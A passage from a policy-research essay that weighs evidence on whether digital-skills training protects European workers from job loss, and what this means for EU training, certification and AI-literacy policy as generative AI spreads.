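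The comparison relies on matching, so the trainees may have been more determined than the people who only wanted help with their job search. The courses covered all kinds of occupational training, not specifically digital skills. In the first version of the study, the gains came mainly from the years when employers were most short of workers. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), training may be a stronger signal when firms have to consider a wider range of applicants. That fits the French hiring experiment, where a basic qualification helped school dropouts most in areas with low unemployment. But the Austrian results suggest that trainees also give up more by being in class when jobs are plentiful.

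The first version also found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. If that holds in Europe, a course in AI tools may not be the best choice for an office worker worried about AI.

### Training people who still have jobs

These evaluations mostly concern jobseekers. *On-the-job training, wages and digitalisation* (Jona-Lasinio and Venturini) studies people in work, using surveys of 112,399 firms in twelve European countries from 2005, 2010 and 2015. Firms that offered any training paid about 9% more on average than similar firms that offered none. Firms that offered training in IT skills paid a further 8–9%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. About a fifth of firms offered IT training, and the share fell from 24% in 2005 to 15% in 2015.

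The estimates are precise, but they compare different firms at a single point in time. The researchers acknowledge that firms with more productive, better-paid staff may train more in order to keep them. The figures are also averages for whole firms, including staff who received no training. If a firm with ten clerks on €30,000 each replaces two of them with software specialists on €50,000, average pay rises by 13%, although the other eight clerks get no raise and two have lost their jobs.

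The results give governments a reason for caution, because among firms that used only outside trainers, IT training went with higher pay except where those trainers included government-funded centres. Public courses may be less useful, or less profitable firms may rely on them more.

None of these studies measured whether digital training prevents layoffs. The Spanish trial included some employed people but did not report their results separately, and the Italian and Austrian measures of time in work combine finding jobs with keeping them. The French finding that computer users were safer during short downturns is more direct evidence on job loss than these evaluations provide, but it concerns computer use, not training.

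Job loss is also hard to study because it is rare. If 2% of workers become unemployed in a year and a course cuts that risk to 1.5%, a one-year trial would, by a standard calculation, need more than 21,000 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial would need only about 2,750 jobseekers to detect a rise in their employment rate from 30% to 35%. A trial of job loss would be more practical in firms that are about to replace their software. If 10% of the staff would otherwise lose their jobs and training cut that share by a quarter, to 7.5%, about 4,000 workers would be enough.

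## What the evidence implies for training in the age of AI

The trials don't settle whether digital training prevents layoffs, but governments have to decide now what to pay for. The four readings of the evidence imply different funding choices, and AI changes some of the conditions under which researchers gathered that evidence.

### European policy in late 2026

The EU wants 80% of people to have at least basic digital skills by 2030, and 60% had them in 2025. The share should have been 65.5% by then to be on course, according to EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* (2026). The European Commission forecasts that it will reach only 68% in 2030 and 80% in 2037 (cited in Misheva, *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, 2026). Meeting the target on time would require a rise of 4 percentage points a year, but the forecast implies about 1.7. Some countries have already passed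 80%, including the Netherlands at 84% and Ireland at 83%, according to Eurostat.

The Union of Skills, adopted by the Commission in 2025, is the EU's overall skills strategy. The European Parliament's research service names "skills portability" as one of the strategy's central deliverables (EPRS, 2026). The aim is for a qualification earned in one member state to be usable in another. The Commission adopted its plans for skills portability on 15 September 2026 as part of a package on labour mobility. InfoEUROPA's *Medidas ambiciosas para reforzar una movilidad laboral justa* (2026) reports that people across the EU should be able to understand a worker's qualifications, and that authorities should formally recognise them where a profession is regulated. New laws in the package still need approval from Parliament and the member states.

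Portability matters most for short courses, which employers abroad are unlikely to know. In 2022 EU member states agreed a recommendation on microcredentials, which record what somebody has learned in a small amount of study. It asks providers to state the same basic facts on each one, including what the learner can do and how the provider assessed it. The European Commission announced a European Digital Skills Certificate in 2020.

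From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the staff who work with them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

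*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies need no standard course or certificate. It advises them to keep records of what they taught, partly because poor AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. Such records may satisfy an inspector, but they won't necessarily help a worker who applies for a job elsewhere.

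The table shows what each reading recommends on five choices that governments face.

| Choice | Productive skill | Signalling | Selection | Learning at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic courses for everyone | Yes, for people who lack skills that employers need | No, since a course that everyone takes does not sort applicants | No, since skilled people were already ahead | Yes, but for people out of work |
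| Certificates | Yes, if an exam checks the skill | Only if better sorting raises output, and then as cheaply as possible | No | Helpful for getting hired, unimportant afterwards |
| Training inside firms | Yes, for general skills that firms won't pay for | No, since employers already know their staff | No, since firms train their favourites anyway | Yes, for staff whom firms overlook |
| Keeping people in work through change | Yes, with training for the new tasks | Yes, since unemployment puts other employers off | No clear gain from training | Yes, this is where the case is strongest |
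| Support for people out of work | Courses in skills that employers lack | Chances to show what they can do | Help with whatever else keeps them out of work | A quick move into a job where they can learn |

### Basic courses for everyone

Mass courses are easiest to justify under the productive-skill reading, provided people retain what they learn. Within three months, the Spanish participants who had sixteen hours of digital lessons had lost most of what they learned. Under the learning-at-work reading, governments should also aim the courses much more narrowly. Richiardi and colleagues recommend retraining for older people in particular, because older people who lose a job often have weak digital skills. They cite Eurostat figures in which 70% of people aged 25–34 had at least basic digital skills, compared with 44% of those aged 55–64.

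A target for the whole population instead encourages governments to teach the people closest to meeting it. Suppose Ingrid, an accounts clerk, sends email, looks up prices, edits photos and banks online, but has never changed a privacy setting. By Eurostat's definition she lacks basic skills, because she has done nothing in the safety area. A half-hour lesson would fix that, whereas a 60-year-old former bricklayer who has never used a computer might need months. A government that wants to reach 80% quickly should therefore teach Ingrid first, although she already has a job and the lesson won't affect whether she keeps it. Under all four readings, teaching people like her first would do almost nothing for employment.

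Misheva reports that current training fails to reach those who most need it, and that much of the money goes to formal education and general digital inclusion. This makes the official figure a less reliable measure of progress, because the share can rise when people just below the threshold cross it, even if those with the worst job prospects see no improvement.

Richiardi and colleagues also simulated a decade without digital change, holding technology in each industry at its 2010 level and removing ten years of growth in digital skills. Earnings inequality and poverty hardly differed. The simulation is weak evidence because it relies on the same imputed scores as the rest of their study, but it gives no reason to expect that raising average skills alone would make incomes more equal.

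### Certificates

When many people hold a certificate, more people may have the skill, but employers learn less from seeing the certificate. Suppose everyone who can build a stock spreadsheet passes an exam, and nobody else does. Without certificates, a recruiter who knows that 40% of applicants have the skill would assume a 40% chance for each of them. Certificates raise that to 100% for people who hold one and lower it to 0% for everyone else. The table shows how these changes depend on how common the skill is.

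| Applicants with the skill | Gain for someone with the certificate | Loss for someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 80 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 95 points |

Teaching the skill to more applicants makes the workforce more capable, but it also turns the certificate from an advantage into a requirement. People who fail the exam then end up worse off than if nobody had been certified. If the EU met its target and certified everyone with basic skills, the certificate would be in the middle row.

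Certificates for attendance are worse than certificates for passing an exam. Suppose 1,000 people take a course, 400 of whom already have the skill and 300 of whom acquire it. All 1,000 get the certificate, so a recruiter assumes a 70% chance that each of them has the skill, and the 700 who have it cannot prove that they do. The same course with a final exam would have taught just as many people and also identified the 700.

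Under both the productive-skill and signalling interpretations, public money should not go to certificates that everyone gets for turning up. The two interpretations have different implications for how hard the exam should be. If digital skills are productive, the exam should match what jobs require, even if nearly everyone passes after training. If the certificate matters mainly as a signal of diligence or ability, an easy exam destroys its value, but a hard one wastes applicants' time.

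A common European format would help a recruiter in Lyon understand a certificate from Gdańsk, but she would still have to decide whether to believe it. In *Skills portability initiative* (2026), the employers' organisation BusinessEurope calls for skills to be easy to understand across borders however people acquired them, without new administrative burdens for small firms. The format may also help the recruiter decide whether to believe the certificate if it states how the provider tested people, as the microcredentials recommendation asks. She could then at least tell a record of forty hours' attendance from a practical exam.

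### Training inside firms

Becker's theory gives governments a reason to subsidise general training, because an employer who pays for it may lose the worker to a competitor. But if the selection reading is right and managers already send their most valued staff on courses, a subsidy mostly pays for training that would have happened anyway. Governments can reduce that waste by paying only for workers whom firms tend to pass over. The learning-at-work reading also suggests this policy, since older, less educated and part-time workers in Cedefop's survey were less likely to train in response to new technology.

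Article 4 does little for these people, since it covers only those who operate or use AI systems for a company. It does not yet cover a sales assistant whose shop plans to install AI next year, and it does not cover a filing clerk whose firm intends to replace them with an AI system.

According to the OECD's *AI and skills*, less than 1% of workers need advanced AI skills, such as model development. More need to be able to use and interpret data. These skills are general, so firms may hesitate to pay for training in them. However, about 40% of employers in manufacturing and finance that had not adopted AI gave a lack of skills as the reason, and firms that want to use a technology they have paid for have a motive to train.

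A certificate adds little to employer-provided training while the worker stays, because the employer can watch her work. It helps if she is laid off and has to show her skills to another firm. A government could require employers that receive a subsidy to give staff a record of their training that other firms would understand, although that would also make it easier for competitors to poach them.

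### Keeping people in work through change

If people learn digital skills mainly at work, those who lose their jobs lose access to training as well as their wages. Workers who had to leave their plant also fared badly in the German robot study. Signalling is another reason to move people directly from one job to the next, since employers may read a spell of unemployment as a bad sign.

Subsidies can keep people in jobs that will disappear anyway, learning a system they will soon stop using instead of starting somewhere else. Protecting current staff may also make it harder for others to find a first job, as happened in German manufacturing. It is therefore important to link support to training for a job that will exist, at the same firm or another.

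The EU has a small scheme of roughly this kind. *EU skills initiative targets car industry jobs in green transition push* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened a €14.5 million Skills Guarantee pilot for workers at carmakers and their suppliers whose jobs are at risk. If training costs €2,000 a person, the money would cover about 7,000 workers. That would be enough for a useful trial of whether training prevents job loss. Such a trial might need about 4,000 people in firms about to change their technology, or more if researchers assigned whole plants instead of individuals. Without a comparison group, the pilot could show how many trainees kept their jobs but not how many would have kept them anyway.

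### Support for people out of work

All four readings suggest that work trials, in which a jobseeker spends some weeks at a firm, could be useful. If digital skills are productive, a trial shows the employer that the applicant has them. If a certificate is only a signal, a trial is a better one, and unlike a certificate, it can't lose value because too many people pass easily. If skilled people do well because of hidden qualities such as reliability, the employer sees those too. And if people learn at work, the trial teaches them. Caseworkers in Germany preferred such trials to the MySkills test for similar reasons.

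This agreement does not show that trials work. Some employers may use trials as free labour, and the people they accept are probably easier to place in jobs than those they refuse. The courses in Trento included an internship and seem to have raised employment, but the evaluation could not separate the effect of the internship from that of the 400 or more hours of teaching.

The readings differ most on what to teach workers before they start a job. Under the productive-skill reading, a jobless warehouse worker might need months of lessons for an office job, even though he can't take work in the meantime. Under the learning-at-work reading, he should learn just enough to get a job and pick up the rest there. Governments could test this by randomly offering some jobseekers a long course and others a short one with a placement.

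### How far the 2010s carry over

Richiardi and colleagues write that their study has "very limited bearings" on AI, because firms were still only experimenting with it in the 2010s. They say the 2020s may be different, but point out that claims of a digital revolution were exaggerated in the 2010s and could be again.

AI weakens one argument for digital training. In the 2010s, digital skills seem to have benefited workers largely by helping them move into office and professional work, which is the work that generative AI can do. Magda and Krząkała (2025) show this overlap with AI in *New and changing risks of labour market attachment*, using the EU Labour Force Survey for 2022. They rated occupations by how far AI's abilities match those the work requires, adjusted the ratings for each country, and looked at how much of their working time people spent on digital devices. The table shows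 the share of their sample of 350,000 workers in each group, with example occupations.

| | Low exposure to AI | High exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no use of digital devices | 40% (cleaners, builders) | 14% (sales workers, teachers) |
| More use of digital devices | 12% (engineers, health professionals) | 34% (office clerks, IT professionals) |

About a quarter of people who hardly use digital devices at work are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with about three-quarters of other workers. A course that moves a builder into an office job therefore also tends to increase his exposure to AI. He will not necessarily lose that job, since AI may make him more productive. But in the American retraining study, workers from exposed occupations gained mostly by moving to less exposed ones, which suggests that moving people into office work is a riskier goal for public training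 than it used to be.

Generative AI may also make other software easier to use. If a clerk can describe the table she wants in ordinary language, she no longer needs to know the spreadsheet formula. The OECD reports that, among small and medium-sized firms that used generative AI and had a skills gap, nearly 40% said it helped them make up for the gap. Under the productive-skill reading, this lowers the return to the operating skills that basic courses teach and raises the return to noticing errors in the output. Whether generative AI helps people get into work depends on whether jobseekers who lacked those skills gain more from it than employers who can now manage with fewer staff.

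The learning-at-work hypothesis also depends on people getting a first job. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026), in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, cite American research that found stagnating employment since late 2024 among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to AI, but no comparable effect on more experienced workers. They suggest that collective agreements will lead European firms to hire less rather than lay people off. If so, the pattern of the 2010s would continue in a harsher form, with people in work still learning but fewer people getting the jobs where they could learn. Their evidence for Europe is indirect, though, and other studies they cite found no clear link between AI exposure and total employment in Denmark or the US.

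### Exposed workers who hardly use computers

Magda and Krząkała argue that the 14% of workers in highly exposed occupations who make little use of digital devices are especially vulnerable. Sales workers and teachers each make up about a quarter of this group, and clerks who record stock and accounts make up another 5%. AI could check out customers or mark homework, and people who rarely use digital tools may find it harder to adapt.

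The group is quite unlike the people governments design basic courses for. Everyone in it has a job, and 47% have a degree. Women are about 6 percentage points more likely than similar men to be in it. The gap is 11 points in countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards and 3 points in older member states. But sex, age, education, parenthood and migration status together hardly predict who belongs to the group, so governments would reach these workers better through their occupations and employers than by targeting older or less educated people.

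The classification records time spent on devices at work, so a teacher who makes videos at home in the evening could still count as a low user. The ratings reflect what occupations required when researchers drew them up. Magda and Krząkała did not follow these workers, so their study shows who might be at risk but not who has lost a job. Many teachers, for example, may keep their jobs because they have secure contracts and pupils who need an adult in the room.

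Using 2024 EU-SILC data from 26 countries, Goodger and colleagues divided exposed workers into those whom AI is more likely to assist and those whom it is more likely to replace. In Greece and Italy, about a third of workers fell into the second category and only 19% into the first. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Denmark had the largest shares of workers in exposed occupations, about two-thirds. But the second category is defined only relative to the EU average: it covers occupations that score above average on exposure and below average on how well AI complements the work. Some workers will therefore always fall into it, whatever effects AI turns out to have. Goodger and colleagues also warn that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may affect complex occupations that current ratings treat as safe.

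### Training and pay for AI skills

The OECD reports that more than half of workers who use AI have received training paid for by their employer, while Goodger and colleagues write that only a minority of workers report any guidance or training on AI. Both can be true, because the OECD figure covers only workers who use AI. The OECD survey was also published in 2023, when few firms had much experience of generative AI.

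Trained AI users were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions, and the OECD concludes that investing in training is worthwhile. That may be right, but firms that train their staff may also introduce AI more carefully, and managers may train the people who are already doing well with it. The same selection problem made it hard to interpret the pay of early computer users.

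Evidence on pay is stronger for specialists than for ordinary users. Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany (2025), in *Skills or Degree?*, analysed about eleven million British job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2024 and found that advertised pay was 23% higher for jobs requiring AI skills, a larger premium than for any degree below a doctorate. Mentions of degree requirements in advertisements for AI jobs fell by 15% over the period. The pay premium is for jobs that ask for AI skills, so it does not show what a receptionist would gain from a short course on using chatbots. Part of it may also reflect the firms that advertise such jobs, many of which probably pay all their staff well.

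Goodger and colleagues state that firms already place a premium on AI skills when hiring, and that these skills may partly make up for disadvantages of age or education. The experiments with invented CVs support the point about hiring but did not measure pay.

The policy brief's recommendations go well beyond its data. It calls for EU training programmes to focus on mid-career workers and women in office jobs, with employers sharing the cost, and for governments to preserve entry-level routes such as apprenticeships. It also recommends that Eurostat collect quarterly figures on AI's effects on employment, pay and training. Better data would be useful however the evidence is interpreted. The training proposals best fit the learning-at-work interpretation, but the brief's analysis only shows which groups are exposed and does not test whether training helps them. The brief also acknowledges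 that the evidence on large public retraining programmes is mixed.

### Cover letters that anyone can write

Before generative AI, a cover letter written for a particular job was a signal in Spence's sense, because it took effort, and probably less for applicants who understood the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com and measured how closely each one matched the job. Employers used to pay more for freelancers who tailored their applications, but no longer did after AI models became available.

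The researchers then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications lost all their value as signals. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability would win work 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The size of these simulated effects depends on how the model represents ability and employers' beliefs, but they illustrate how able people who could once prove themselves in writing lose work when others can write equally good letters.

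Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing platform that introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters. Freelancers with access to the tool wrote letters that better matched the advertisements, and they received more replies. But across the platform, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by 51%, and employers gave more weight to freelancers' past work.

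AI could make some digital credentials weaker signals of skill. A chatbot can answer a multiple-choice test about software, so an unsupervised home exam is weaker evidence than it was when Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that such tests raised freelancers' pay. Supervised exams and practical tasks should hold their value better, but they cost more to run.

If employers in ordinary labour markets react as those on the platforms did, they will rely more on references, work histories and interviews. This would hurt school leavers and people who have been out of work for years, since they have little recent work to show. A firm with 300 polished applications may also use AI to sort them. The AI Act treats such systems as high-risk, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main obligations for them from August 2026 to December 2027.
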